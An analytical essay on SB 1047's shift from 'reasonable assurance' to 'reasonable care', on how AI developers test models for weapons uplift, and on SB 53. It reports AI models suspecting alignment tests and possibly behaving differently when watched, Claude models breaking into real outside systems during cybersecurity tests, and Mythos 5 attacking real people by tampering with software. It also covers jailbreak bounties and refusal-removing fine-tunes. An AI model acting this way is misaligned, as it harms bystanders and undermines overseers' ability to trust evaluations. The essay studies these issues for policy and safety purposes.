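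Reasonable care can require a lot of testing. Suppose each attempt to get a model to do a dangerous task costs $50. Going from 300 failed attempts to 30,000 would cost about $1.5 million more and lower the upper bound on the model's success rate from 1 in 100 to 1 in 10,000. If the harm would be $500 million in damage, the extra attempts are worth running under Hand's formula when they raise the chance of averting it by more than 0.3 percentage points. But unlike a developer that needs reasonable assurance, a developer with a duty of care can stop once another test would cost more than it is worth, even if it still doesn't know whether the model is dangerous.

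The developer also no longer had to say in advance which test results would count as a pass. It needed a testing procedure before training and a record of its specific tests and results before release. Calvin's explanation was that testing can be iterative, which is a good reason to let developers add and replace tests but a poor reason to let them see the scores before deciding which are acceptable. Nothing in the enrolled text prevented them from doing that. A company could still have chosen to write thresholds into its protocol. It also had to describe when it would shut the model down, which is hard to do without naming some level of danger.

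Another August addition let the testing procedure take safeguards into account "as appropriate." Testing with safeguards on makes sense for a model that runs only on the developer's own computers, because that is the version users will get. The same test would mislead for a model whose weights anyone can download, because users can remove the safeguards. The developer would have decided which test was appropriate, and a court might have reviewed that decision.

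### What developers still had to do

Before releasing a covered model, or using it for anything beyond training, evaluation and legal compliance, a developer had to assess whether the model was "reasonably capable" of causing or materially enabling a critical harm. That clause does not include the words "reasonable care", so a developer that skipped the assessment could not have argued that a careful company would have skipped it too.

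The developer also had to:

- record its specific tests and results in enough detail for third parties to repeat them, and keep the records until five years after it stopped offering the model
- describe in its protocol how the tests dealt with later modifications, including fine-tuning, new tools and the removal of safeguards
- describe how the tests dealt with the possibility that the model could help to modify models, or create another covered model, in a way that might lead to a critical harm
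- review its procedures and safeguards every year
- hire an independent auditor every year from 2026.

In *Guide to SB 1047*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz wrote that developers would have to publish their test results. The enrolled text required them to publish redacted versions of the protocol and the audit report, but they had to keep the test records, not publish them. The "third parties" who could have repeated the tests were therefore mainly the auditors, who had a right to see the unredacted material they needed.

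The July amendments had already dropped the requirement that developers get an auditor's certificate before release, replacing it with a yearly audit. In August, Wiener brought the first audits forward by two years, but the state had until 1 January 2027 to issue binding rules for them. For the first year, auditors would have had only general "best practices for auditors" to follow. They would also have had to check compliance with every duty in the section, including the duty of care, and so judge whether the developer had tested carefully enough.

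One August change made testing harder to pass. The July text excluded harms from information that was "publicly accessible" from sources other than a covered model, so a developer could have argued that every step its model gave for making a pathogen was already in some journal. The enrolled text excluded only information reasonably accessible to "an ordinary person." Calvin gives the example of a model that pieces together obscure virology papers as an expert would. Harm from such a model would count under the new wording. A fair test would therefore compare people who have the model with ordinary people searching on their own. Comparing the model's answers with all published work would no longer have been enough.

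Another change seems to have been a drafting slip. The enrolled text counted a fine-tuned copy as a derivative if the fine-tuning used no more than 3 × 10^25 operations and cost more than $10 million. Wiener had added the dollar figure to keep small companies from becoming "developers" when they fine-tuned somebody else's model. Read literally, this definition excluded all cheap fine-tuning, including the kind that removes a model's refusals for a few dollars. thezvi read the bill as making the original developer responsible for cheap fine-tunes, which was surely the intention. A court would probably have agreed, since the bill told courts to construe it liberally. The protocol also had to cover modifications made "by any means," so a developer could not safely have ignored cheap fine-tuning in its tests.

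### The ban on release

The enrolled text still prohibited a developer from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The ban did not mention care or what the developer knew, so on a literal reading a developer could violate it by releasing a model whose danger nobody could have found.

The word "unreasonable" makes that reading less likely. The *SB 1047 Section-By-Section Summary* defines an unreasonable risk as one "that a reasonable person would not find reasonable," and a reasonable person can judge only from the information available. If a court had judged the risk by what careful testing would have revealed by the release date, a developer that tested well and found little would usually have satisfied both the duty of care and the ban. The Assembly's floor analysis, which CalMatters reprints, also states that the bill "does not impose strict liability on developers"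 for harms that third parties cause.

The ban still mattered on this milder reading. A developer might test its model carefully, discover that it was dangerous, and install the best known safeguards, only to find them too weak. The developer would have acted carefully up to that point, but the ban would have prevented it from releasing the model. The ban made this result explicit, though a court applying the duty of care might well have reached it too, because holding a model back is also a precaution.

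The ban on releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk could not replace "reasonable assurance," however. To enforce the ban, the state would have had to show that such a risk existed, which is hard when the tests are inconclusive. Under the July text, the state could have relied on the weakness of the evidence, because the developer's protocol had to provide assurance. After August, a developer that had investigated carefully and still did not know how dangerous its model was could probably have released it lawfully.

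Two smaller edits changed the ban's reach in opposite directions. One narrowed it by replacing "can" with "will", so that the ban depended on how likely a model was to cause harm rather than on whether it was able to. This helps a developer with a capable model and strong safeguards. The developer still had to assess the model's capabilities before release, and then judge whether anyone was likely to use them to cause harm.

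The other August edit extended the ban, which in July had covered commercial and public use, to a developer's internal use of an unreleased model, for example to write its software. Use exclusively for training, evaluation or legal compliance was exempt. This exemption also let developers give an unfinished model to outside testers, which the July wording had arguably prevented until the model had been tested.

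### Four factors for judging care

The enrolled text listed four considerations for deciding whether a developer had taken reasonable care:

1. the quality of its safety and security protocol
2. how faithfully it implemented and followed the protocol
3. how the protocol and its implementation measured up against those of other companies whose models were about as powerful
4. how well and how rigorously it investigated, documented, evaluated and managed the risk of critical harm.

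All four factors were "relevant but not conclusive," so the quality of a developer's protocol would not by itself have decided its case.

Most of this list dates from February. Wiener's first text required the Frontier Model Division to draft model jury instructions for lawsuits by people injured by an AI model's hazardous capability. Its five factors for those instructions already covered the rigor of the developer's protocol, the comparison with other developers and the care taken in investigating risks. The 3 July amendments condensed the list and introduced the phrase "investigation, documentation, evaluation, and management," which the August text kept.

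The enrolled text dropped some of the February list's language. The February list mentioned capability testing by name, while the enrolled text covered it only under "evaluation." February's last factor judged the developer's measurements as far as was "reasonably possible given the state of the art." That phrase could have excused a developer for missing what nobody could measure, but it also invited comparison with the best methods available. The enrolled text also dropped the question of whether full compliance would have avoided the harm. That question made sense in a lawsuit by an injured person, but it would not have helped a court decide whether a company was being careful before anything had gone wrong.

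The August version gave the factors more legal force by writing them into the statute. A court would have had to treat them as relevant whenever the state accused a developer of carelessness, whereas in February they were material for a draft that the Judicial Council could reject. For the first time, the bill itself gave some guidance on the meaning of its central standard. The June definition of reasonable assurance had established only that certainty was not required.

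### How competitors could move the standard

Comparing developers with one another could have raised the standard or lowered it. Suppose five companies have comparably powerful models, but only one removes its model's refusals before testing whether the model can help with biological weapons, while the other four use similar, weaker protocols. The bill did not specify whether to compare a developer with the best of its competitors or with most of them. In a case against one of the four, the state would have cited the leader, and the defense would have cited the other three. If those three adopted the better test, the remaining company would have had little industry practice to cite in its defense.

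If none of the five companies had tested its models with refusals removed, each could have cited the others' practice in its defense. The words "not conclusive" would have let a court answer, as Hand did in *The T. J. Hooper*, that a whole industry can be careless. The first and fourth factors would also have helped the state, because they concern the quality of a developer's work, regardless of how it compares with others' work. But a jury would have needed an expert to explain why every company should have run a test that none of them ran.

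The requirement to publish protocols would have made these comparisons easier, though developers could redact trade secrets and anything whose release would endanger public safety. The details of a test for biological weapons could be redacted on both grounds. The comparisons would have been least useful for the first company to train a model much more powerful than any other, because no other developer would have been comparable. That company would also have had the least experience to draw on.

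The February version of the bill had a stricter rule on known testing weaknesses. Under the August version, ignoring a weakness that a competitor had discovered would only have counted against a developer as one factor in judging whether it had taken reasonable care.

The second factor, faithfulness to the protocol, might also have discouraged developers from committing to ambitious protocols. A developer that promised demanding tests and ran most of them could have looked worse on that factor than one that promised little and did all of it. The first and third factors encouraged stronger protocols, since a thin one would have scored badly on quality. The net effect would have depended on how courts weighed the factors, which the bill left open.

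### The other August changes

Along with the new wording, the August amendments narrowed when the state could seek civil penalties. Under the July text, it could seek one for any violation from 2026. The maximum was 10 percent of the cost of the computing power used in training for a first violation and 30 percent for later ones. The August amendments kept those percentages but limited penalties for breaches of developers' safety duties to violations that caused death, bodily harm, property damage or theft, or that constituted "an imminent risk or threat to public safety."

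For a developer deciding how much to spend on tests, the change to penalties probably mattered more than the change from "reasonable assurance" to "reasonable care." If Wiener had changed only the standard, the state could still have sought about $10 million from the developer of a $100 million model for careless testing alone, before anyone was hurt. With the new penalties, even if the bill had kept "reasonable assurance," the state could have argued that the developer's evidence was too thin but could not have fined the company for that without some harm or an imminent threat.

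Rough numbers support this. Chris Painter of METR had told legislators that testing cost up to several million dollars. If a developer could save $3 million by skipping tests and risked a $10 million penalty, the expected penalty would have exceeded the saving if the state won more than 30 percent of such cases. After August, the developer would have faced that penalty only if the violation led to harm or an imminent threat. Most of the remaining financial pressure came from damages after an accident, which a developer that thought its model was safe would have heavily discounted.

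The amendments also removed the penalty of perjury. A senior officer still had to sign a yearly statement much like the old certificate, but a lie in it would have fallen under existing California law on false documents submitted to public agencies.

The amendments dropped the Frontier Model Division and gave its main tasks to the existing Government Operations Agency, under a Board of Frontier Models that grew from five members to nine. The agency had to issue guidance on developers' duties by 2027 and update it every year, whereas the July text had set no deadline. Developers still only had to "consider" the guidance. Campus Technology's *California AI Regulation Bill Advances to Assembly Vote with Key Amendments* (2024) described reasonable care as including adherence to the safety standards of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, but the bill did not require developers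 to follow those standards.

### Whether a court could act before harm

Commentators disagreed about whether the state could still sue before a model caused harm. Brookings wrote that the attorney general could now sue only "once critical harm is imminent or has already occurred." In a letter to Governor Newsom on 21 August, Anthropic (2024) wrote that the attorney general could still enforce the whole bill through injunctions, "including before any harm has occurred."

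Anthropic was right. The enrolled text let the attorney general bring a civil action for "a violation of this chapter" and then listed the available remedies. Only the clause on penalties required harm or imminent risk. A separate clause allowed injunctions (court orders to do something or stop doing it) and declaratory relief (a court ruling on what the law requires) without that condition.

The July text allowed penalties without any harm, but a court could order a developer to modify, shut down or delete a model only if the model had already caused harm or posed an imminent risk. In August, Wiener moved that condition from injunctions to penalties, so the state could ask a court to intervene before there was harm or an imminent risk but could no longer fine a company that early.

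Brookings also overstated how bad the harm had to be for a penalty. The penalty clause did not require a critical harm, so a violation that led to one person's injury or modest property damage would have been enough. thezvi made the same mistake in his short summary, although his longer reading of the clause correctly distinguished penalties from injunctions.

Winning an early injunction would have been difficult. Calvin explains that California courts grant one only against wrongful acts that threaten irreparable injury, a bar he calls "high but reachable when truly necessary." Mass casualties are plainly irreparable, but the state would have had to show that the developer's conduct threatened to cause them. That would have been hard if the developer's tests were too weak to reveal whether its model was dangerous. A narrower request might have had a better chance, such as an order to publish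 a missing protocol or carry out an assessment the developer had skipped.

The state might also have learned of a problem too late. It would have received the redacted protocol before training and could have asked for the full version. But the developer would have had up to 30 days after release to submit the compliance statement, which included the outcome of its assessment. Until then, the attorney general would have known what the developer planned to test, but probably not what it had found, unless an employee reported it under the bill's whistleblower protections.

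### Verdicts on the amended bill

Brookings concluded that the new wording probably meant "less rigor in safety and more certainty in the legal environment." The wording did require less rigor where tests were inconclusive, since a careful developer no longer had to resolve the doubt before release. It is less clear that it required less where the danger was known and precautions were easy, because a duty of care can require a developer to keep improving a model that is already fairly safe. The claim about legal certainty is only partly right. Judges know how to apply reasonable care, and the four factors gave them a starting point, but no court had yet decided how many tests a careful AI company runs.

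thezvi likewise called reasonable care "a more relaxed standard." He was more worried about enforcement, and found it "rather scary" that the state would issue serious fines only after large harms. He still thought this was the best light-touch bill that supporters would ever get, mainly because companies would have to publish their safety plans and outsiders could then criticize them. That benefit did not depend on the change of standard. It came from the August requirement to publish protocols, which under the July text had gone only to the state.

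In a letter signed by its chief executive, Dario Amodei, Anthropic wrote that the bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs," but that it was not certain. Amodei valued the requirement that every company adopt a protocol, "whose details are up to them," and be honest about it. The enrolled text gave developers less freedom than that phrase suggests, because the protocol had to contain protections that would satisfy the duty of care. For example, thezvi wrote that a hypothetical protocol in which Meta simply laughs at safety would meet the bill's definition but not the requirements in the next section.

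Amodei also argued that the bill would deter harm by clarifying existing tort law and linking a company's liability to the quality of its protocol. The link was direct only in cases the attorney general brought, because the four factors applied to the duties in the bill. An injured person would have had to sue under ordinary negligence law, where the published protocol could have served as evidence.

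His remaining concerns were mostly about the influence the state would have before any harm occurred. Auditors would check compliance with the whole bill, including "reasonable care", and a state agency would write the binding rules for audits. Anthropic feared that vague language might let the agency control safety practices indirectly, though it did not expect this to happen. Under the bill's wording, the agency could not have made a developer adopt its safety guidance, and developers would not have had to follow an auditor's recommendations. But a published report finding that a company had tested carelessly would have helped the attorney general and embarrassed the company.

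The amendments removed early fines, perjury and the new regulator. According to the Senate's analysis, the Assembly's amendments from June to August "drastically narrow the requirements imposed on developers." Martin Casado, a general partner at Andreessen Horowitz, dismissed the amendments as "window dressing" that did not address the real criticisms, according to SC Media's *Changes to controversial California AI safety bill fail to satisfy critics*, but that is hard to defend as a description of what changed.

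Casado had a better case if the real criticisms were about who should be responsible for misuse. The amendments required a closer causal link between the developer and the harm, and they spared small companies that fine-tuned other people's models. But the developer of an open model still had to test for what others might do to it, and could not release it if the resulting risk was unreasonable. Casado's firm wanted the law to regulate harmful uses of AI, and Wiener had not moved the bill in that direction.

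SC Media also quoted Dane Grace, a technical solutions manager at the security company Brinqa, who asked about "reasonable care": "Who evaluates this? A government board?" The Board of Frontier Models would have approved guidance and rules for audits, but it would have had no power to judge an individual company. The developer would have judged its own care before release, an auditor would have reviewed it once a year, and a court would have judged it only if the attorney general sued.

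## What developers' own tests have been able to rule out

SB 1047 never took effect, so no developer has had to give the assurance that its earlier versions would have required. But some developers have since faced a similar question under their own policies, when they wanted to establish, before releasing a model, that it was too weak to help someone build a weapon.

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy sets capability thresholds and requires stronger protections for models that reach them. Anthropic's *Activating ASL3 protections* says the company must also apply those protections if it has not determined that a model is "sufficiently far below" a threshold. An inconclusive test therefore leads to the same precautions as one showing that the model has reached the threshold, much as the February 2024 bill required safeguards from a developer that could not exclude a hazardous capability.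 Claude Opus 4, released in May 2025, was the first model Anthropic released under these protections.

### Claude Opus 4

The threshold, which Anthropic calls ASL-3, is the ability to significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds, such as an undergraduate science degree, obtain and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic reported its results in a system card, the document a developer publishes about a model's tests when it releases the model. Most of the tests were "rule-out" tests, meant to show that a model is below a threshold. "Rule-in" tests, meant to show that a model has crossed one, are harder to run.

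In the most realistic test, a controlled trial, groups of 8 to 10 contractors had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. One group had only basic internet resources, while the others also had a Claude model without its safeguards. The consulting firm Deloitte graded the plans. Anthropic runs such trials because quiz scores don't measure whether a model's knowledge is useful in practice. It uses the internet as the comparison because that is the easiest alternative for people to use.

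| Group | Average score | Ratio to the internet-only group |
|---|---|---|
| Internet only | 25% ± 13% | 1 |
| With Claude Sonnet 4, a weaker model | 42% ± 11% | 1.70 |
| With Claude Opus 4 | 63% ± 13% | 2.53 |

Anthropic had decided that a ratio of up to 2.8 would keep the risk acceptable and that a ratio of 5 or more would add significant risk. Opus 4's ratio was below 2.8, but a ratio from groups this small is very uncertain. If the internet-only group's true average were 20%, well within the reported margin, the same Opus 4 score would give a ratio of 3.15. Anthropic concluded that the result was too close to rule out ASL-3.

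The ratio could not have reached 5, because the internet-only group averaged 25% and even perfect plans would have scored only four times as high. On this measure, the trial could rule out the danger or leave it uncertain, but could not confirm it.

The other biology tests pointed in different directions:

- On two long virology tasks, Anthropic treated scores below 50% as ruling the threshold out and scores above 80% as ruling it in. Opus 4 scored 83% on one and 72% on the other.
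- On 33 questions about biological weapons, Opus 4 beat experts on 17, well short of the 27 that would have caused concern. The previous model had beaten them on 18. Anthropic considered the human grading unreliable.
- On a test of designing virus DNA that gets past the screening at gene synthesis companies, Opus 4 could produce fragments that assembled correctly or fragments that evaded screening, but none that did both.
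- On virology questions with images, even the previous model had scored above the expert average of 22.1%, so the test could no longer rule anything out.

Deloitte's biosecurity staff also questioned the model for three days. They reported that it substantially increased risk in parts of the process of acquiring a weapon, but also made critical errors that would have stopped many attackers. Every participant's plan in the trial also contained critical failures.

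A company that wanted to call Opus 4 safe could have cited these results. Anthropic instead released it under the stronger protections as a precaution, and said it was still working out whether the model needed them. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) explains that determining a model's status takes longer as the model approaches a threshold. The tests are therefore slowest and least decisive for the models that matter most, which is awkward for any law that makes release depend on assurance.

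The biology results also covered only part of the threshold. Anthropic ran no chemical weapons tests of its own and relied on analysis by British and American government institutes. A US nuclear agency ran the nuclear and radiological tests and gave the company only high-level results.

Still, the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025) compared seven large developers and found that only Anthropic had reported a trial of this kind.

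### ChatGPT Agent

OpenAI made a similar decision two months later. Its *ChatGPT Agent System Card*, published on 17 July 2025, describes a model that can do long research tasks, operate a web browser and run code. OpenAI treated the model as having "High" capability in biology and chemistry, the level in its own policy at which a model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. It wrote that it did not have "definitive evidence" that the model could do this, but was taking a precautionary approach. It repeated those words in the system card for a later model, GPT-5.

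Anthropic said it could not show that the capability was absent, while OpenAI said it could not show that it was present. A developer with completely inconclusive tests could truthfully say both. But only Anthropic's statement addresses whether a developer can meet an assurance standard. OpenAI's does not, because a company can lack definitive evidence of a danger that it thinks is quite likely.

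Test scores alone do not seem to explain OpenAI's decision. *ChatGPT Agent evals and safeguards*, a commentary on LessWrong, reports that the model performed about as well as earlier models such as o3 on OpenAI's tests for dangerous capabilities. It also says this was the first time OpenAI's case for safety depended on its safeguards and not just on the model's limits.

### The same doubt in 2026

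A year later, OpenAI was still classifying models this way. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 August update* treats two new models as High in biology and chemistry, and in cybersecurity. The closest parallel to Opus 4, though, is the model Anthropic released on 1 September 2026. The public version, Claude Fable 5.1, has extra safeguards in biology and cybersecurity. Vetted users can get the same model with looser safeguards as Claude Mythos 5.1.

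By then Anthropic had two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. CB-1 closely resembles the old ASL-3 threshold and covers help with known weapons. A model reaches CB-2 if it can substitute for the world-leading specialists whose scarcity is the main barrier to developing new weapons.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) is not entirely consistent about CB-1. The summary says the company judges the model to have CB-1 capabilities, but the detailed section says it is "difficult to say with full confidence" whether a model passes the threshold. The test results suggest that this model does. It scored 81% and 87% on the long virology tasks, both above the 80% mark, and 58% on the virology questions with images, compared with 22% for experts.

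More than a year of further testing had not produced a firm answer, partly because Anthropic had less need of one. The company says in the card that when safeguards already keep a risk low, it may spend less time discussing whether a model has crossed the threshold. This is a sensible use of a safety team's time, and SB 1047 had moved in the same direction in June 2024, when its drafters replaced hazardous capabilities with unreasonable risk.

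Anthropic did reach a conclusion on CB-2. It judged that the model had not crossed the threshold, "with some uncertainty". Most of the evidence came from people working with the model:

- Experts rated its help on a scale from 0 to 4, where 4 meant the insight of a world-leading expert. The biologists' median was 2. Two of the chemists rated it comparable to a knowledgeable specialist, but a third gave it 0. Nobody gave it a 4.
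- Five teams, each pairing biologists with experts in using language models, had 16 hours to plan a defense against an engineered crop fungus. Two teams included specialists in plant disease and three did not. The graders could not reliably tell the specialists' work from the generalists', and the best generalist team outscored one of the specialist teams on every measure.
- Reviewers found few original ideas, plans that were too optimistic until somebody challenged them, and errors of scale by a factor of ten or more.

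The crop exercise casts some doubt on the finding that the model cannot replace specialists, but does not refute it. The task was defensive, and beating a plant pathologist is easier than matching one of the world's few leading weapons scientists. One chemist rated the model nearly useless and two rated it as good as a specialist, so the conclusion can depend on whom the company invited. MCNAIR's *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, an outside assessment, also notes that the finding depends heavily on labor-intensive tests.

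Anthropic gave the public version the same expanded biology safeguards it had chosen for the previous model, rather than relying on its finding alone.

Its next model, Claude Mythos 5.2, went through a similar exercise that autumn. The blog post *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the results. Graders estimated that people would have needed 15 working days to reproduce the teams' reports without the model, up from 8.4 for Claude Opus 5.5. Of the 16 participants, 13 said they could not have finished one scenario in time without it, and 14 said the same of the other. But no report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility.

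Mowshowitz agreed that the model was below CB-2, but wanted to know what number would have put it above. This is a good criticism, because if nobody states a cutoff in advance, each increase can look like another modest improvement. Anthropic had warned in 2025 that gradual gains on one of its biology tests could hide the crossing of an important threshold.

### How much depends on the testers

That test, a set of "creative biology" questions, also shows how much a score depends on elicitation. Opus 4 averaged 0.45 across the questions, about the same as its predecessor. When Anthropic took the best of 30 answers to each question, the score rose to 0.81, nearly twice as high.

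Anthropic preferred the average because the answers are hard to verify, so an attacker would not know which of the 30 was right. That is reasonable for a novice working alone, but less so for a team with a laboratory, which could try several answers and keep the one that works. Anthropic was using these questions to study how the model might help sophisticated groups. On the long virology tasks, the company did give the model credit for success within five attempts.

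Removing a model's refusals does not always produce the highest score. On one virology task, the finished versions of the Claude 4 models did better than the "helpful-only" versions, which Anthropic had not trained to refuse. In 2026, the helpful-only version of Mythos 5.1 still occasionally refused or underperformed on dangerous biology tasks. Anthropic believed this did not significantly affect its conclusions.

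Test results also depend on the users' skill. Anthropic asked some of its own science fellows to try designing a new or enhanced biological agent with Mythos 5.1. The fellows found that they needed their own expertise to phrase questions that drew out useful information. Less knowledgeable testers might therefore have judged the model less capable.

Most of these problems make a model look less capable than it is, though scores can also be too high. On some of the computational biology tasks in 2025, the models did well by finding published answers instead of working the problems out. A developer that wants assurance has more reason to worry about underestimates, because those can lead it to release a dangerous model.

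### Models that suspect a test

Biology tests measure what a model can do, while alignment tests measure how it tends to behave, such as whether it deceives users or breaks out of the systems meant to contain it. SB 1047 covered such behavior because the critical harms it defined included serious crimes by a model acting with little human oversight.

A model that recognizes an alignment test may behave better than it would in ordinary use. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, published by the British government's AI Security Institute on 2 December 2026, reports that in the institute's tests, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases.

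If that suspicion completely changed the model's behavior, only about 40 of 1,000 clean runs would show how the model acts without it, and 40 clean runs are too few to rule out misbehavior in 7% of such cases. If the suspicion changed nothing, all 1,000 would count. We can't tell from the 96% figure which is closer to the truth.

Anthropic researchers used tools that read a model's internal activity to find audit conversations in which awareness of a test was connected to a concrete choice. They found this in 43% of conversations for Mythos 5.2, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models, according to the LessWrong writer cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*. cheema complains that the company gave little or no estimate of how much this awareness changed the model's behavior, or in which direction. Without that estimate, readers cannot tell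 how much to discount a good result.

The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* reports that in about 29% of conversations in Anthropic's main set of behavioral tests, Mythos Preview, an earlier model, privately considered that it was being tested. It did so especially often in scenarios about resisting shutdown or working with high autonomy. The three percentages come from different measures, so they do not form a trend. The institute concludes that testing before release cannot be the main means of control, and that developers should release models in stages and watch them closely in use.

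Even a search through records of past behavior can miss things. In July 2026, Anthropic had an AI agent search about 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests and reported three cases in which Claude models had broken into real outside systems. In August, while gathering transcripts for the testing organization METR, staff found a fourth case in a set the search had missed. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), the company then searched roughly 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious. The second search supports a much stronger claim than the first, but few people would have known the first was too narrow if Anthropic had not happened to look again.

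### Problems that tests did find

When a model suspects that it is being tested, its bad behavior loses much less value as evidence than its good behavior does. During a British government cybersecurity test in July 2026, Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the task, by tampering with software. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues recreated the situation in simulations (*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, 2026). The model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were part of the simulation. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that an attack would harm real people. The researchers recommend counting such behavior as important evidence of a problem even when the model believes that nothing is real.

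Developers do sometimes act on worrying results even when doing so makes their models more expensive to run or less useful. Anthropic added filters to Opus 4 knowing that they would moderately increase computing costs and block some legitimate requests. In September 2026, Anthropic chose a wide safety margin for Fable 5.1 because it was better at hacking than earlier models, and kept blocking some harmless cybersecurity work.

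The test results affected what the public could do with both models, so the tests are more than a formality. This does not show how many problems the tests miss.

### Testing the safeguards

A developer that cannot rule out a capability can still try to show that users will not be able to use it. Anthropic's main safeguard for Opus 4 was a set of classifiers, separate AI models that read users' requests and Claude's answers and block a narrow range of information about biological weapons. Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) argues that the classifiers and its other safeguards met the company's standard.

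To test the classifiers before the release, Anthropic put them on an older model and offered outsiders rewards for finding a "universal jailbreak", a way of prompting that reliably gets past all the protections. This and other testing turned up a small number of potentially effective jailbreaks, which the company says it found fixes for. It planned to respond to new ones within days or weeks, and had other systems to review conversations afterwards.

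Like a capability test, this kind of search cannot prove that nothing is left to find. But the testers attack the real safeguards instead of a stand-in, and a company that runs the model itself can keep fixing those safeguards after release. Anthropic expected to need such fixes and wrote that its first version would "almost certainly not be perfect".

### Which claims came close to assurance

The best case for assurance is probably Claude Sonnet 4, the weaker model in the 2025 trial. Anthropic concluded that it was below the ASL-3 threshold. Its ratio was 1.70, well under the 2.8 line the company had stated, and Deloitte's staff found the model similar to the previous one.

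Even this case had gaps. The trial used an early version of Sonnet 4 that was probably less capable than the finished one. On the long virology tasks, Anthropic reported scores of 55% and 63.5% for Sonnet 4, both between the rule-out line of 50% and the rule-in line of 80%, a range that called for more evaluation. The higher score was the best result from several versions of the model, including, for part of the task, one made without refusals. Anthropic responded that Sonnet 4 remained below the rule-in line, but ruling out a danger requires a score below 50%.

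Anthropic also said it could "confidently" rule out the next threshold, ASL-4, for Opus 4, which concerned substantial help to state weapons programs. The evidence included two days of questioning by one expert and six computational biology tasks, four of which gave clearly reassuring results. The creative biology questions had no pass mark, and Anthropic described its work on the threat itself as preliminary. The tests were rough, so the conclusion was plausible mainly because the expert thought the model was no better than its predecessor and a long way from the threshold.

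Anthropic's finding that Opus 4 might have crossed ASL-3 and OpenAI's classification of ChatGPT Agent came from diligent inquiry, and neither company claimed more than that about what its model could do. The CB-2 finding for Mythos 5.1 falls somewhere between inquiry and assurance, because Anthropic reached a conclusion but thought it wise to add safeguards in case that conclusion was wrong.

Anthropic wrote that its safeguards made catastrophic risk from CB-1 capabilities low, "but still not negligible". Such a claim can amount to reasonable assurance if the evidence for it is strong enough.

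Claims about alignment were weaker. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) calls it "very unlikely" that the company's models have severe hidden faults that affect their behavior everywhere. If they did, the report rates it only "somewhat likely" that the company's other defenses would prevent a catastrophe, which is less confidence than an auditor would need to sign a set of accounts. The report also lists the possibility that models recognize tests more often than the company believes.

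Anthropic asked METR to review that part of the report. Anthropic could have redacted the review or blocked its publication but did neither, and METR did not change its conclusions. However, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, describe their work as relatively lightweight and based solely on the company's own internal report, whereas a financial auditor has to gather evidence independently.

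## After the veto: SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the federal bills of 2026

Governor Newsom's *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024) does not mention "reasonable care" or "reasonable assurance." Newsom objected first to regulating models by the size and cost of their training. He wrote that a smaller, specialized model might be just as dangerous, so the bill could give the public "a false sense of security." He also objected that the bill ignored whether people would use a model in high-risk settings, for critical decisions or with sensitive data, and that it applied "stringent standards" to large systems even when they performed the most basic functions.

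Newsom's other objection was that rules should be informed by "an empirical trajectory analysis of AI systems and capabilities," and he pointed to guidance that the US AI Safety Institute was developing. He did not discuss how good a developer's tests should be, or whether the state should be able to sue before any harm. He came closest when he mentioned "stringent standards," but his complaint there was about which systems the bill covered. His stated reasons for the veto therefore had nothing to do with the August change of wording.

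Newsom agreed with Wiener that California could not wait for a catastrophe and that developers had to adopt safety protocols. Exactly a year after the veto, he signed Wiener's next bill, SB 53, which uses the same threshold of 10^26 training operations as SB 1047 and takes no more account than SB 1047 did of where people use a model. He may have changed his mind about thresholds, or they may have mattered less to him than the veto message suggests. SB 53 requires much less of developers, which probably made it easier to sign.

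### The working group's report

After the veto, Newsom convened a group of experts to advise the state. One of its three leaders was Fei-Fei Li, the Stanford researcher who had opposed SB 1047. The group's conclusions appeared on 17 June 2025 in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025). The group drew on case studies to propose principles for "evidence-based" legislation, according to a law firm's summary, *California Frontier AI Working Group Issues Final Report on Frontier Model Regulation* (Inside Global Tech, 2025).

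The group counted simulations, comparisons with other industries and adversarial testing as evidence, along with records of past accidents. In adversarial testing, testers deliberately try to make a model do harm. A legislature that followed this advice could act on a worrying test result before anybody was hurt.

The abstract of *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* describes the report's approach as "trust but verify." The group wanted companies to disclose more about their safety practices and testing, outsiders to evaluate models, employees who reported dangers to be protected, and the state to collect incident reports. It did not endorse a particular bill or specify how much confidence a company's tests should provide.

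In SB 53's opening findings, the Legislature credits the group with "sound principles" and closely follows several of them. One finding lists whistleblower protections and public information as key instruments of transparency but leaves out third-party evaluations, which the group's version also included.

### What SB 53 requires

SB 53's main duties apply to "large frontier developers," companies that have trained or begun to train a model above the threshold and had more than $500 million in revenue the previous year, counting affiliates. Under the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), such a company must "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a frontier AI framework. The framework must describe how the company "approaches" ten subjects. Those closest to testing are:

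- the thresholds it uses to decide whether a model has capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk, and how it assesses them
- the mitigations it applies after those assessments
- how it reviews the assessments and the adequacy of the mitigations before releasing a model or using it extensively inside the company
- its use of third parties to assess risks and mitigations.

A catastrophic risk is a "foreseeable and material" risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve a model giving expert-level help with weapons, carrying out a cyberattack or certain serious crimes without meaningful human oversight, or escaping the control of its developer or user.

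Under SB 53, the company must publish summaries of its risk assessments, the results, and the extent of outside evaluators' involvement when it releases a model. SB 1047 would have given the public less, because its enrolled text required companies to keep their test results on file but not to publish them. However, those records had to be detailed enough for a third party to repeat the tests. SB 53 requires only summaries, so outsiders are less able to check the results.

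Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule it chooses, the company must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from its internal use of models.

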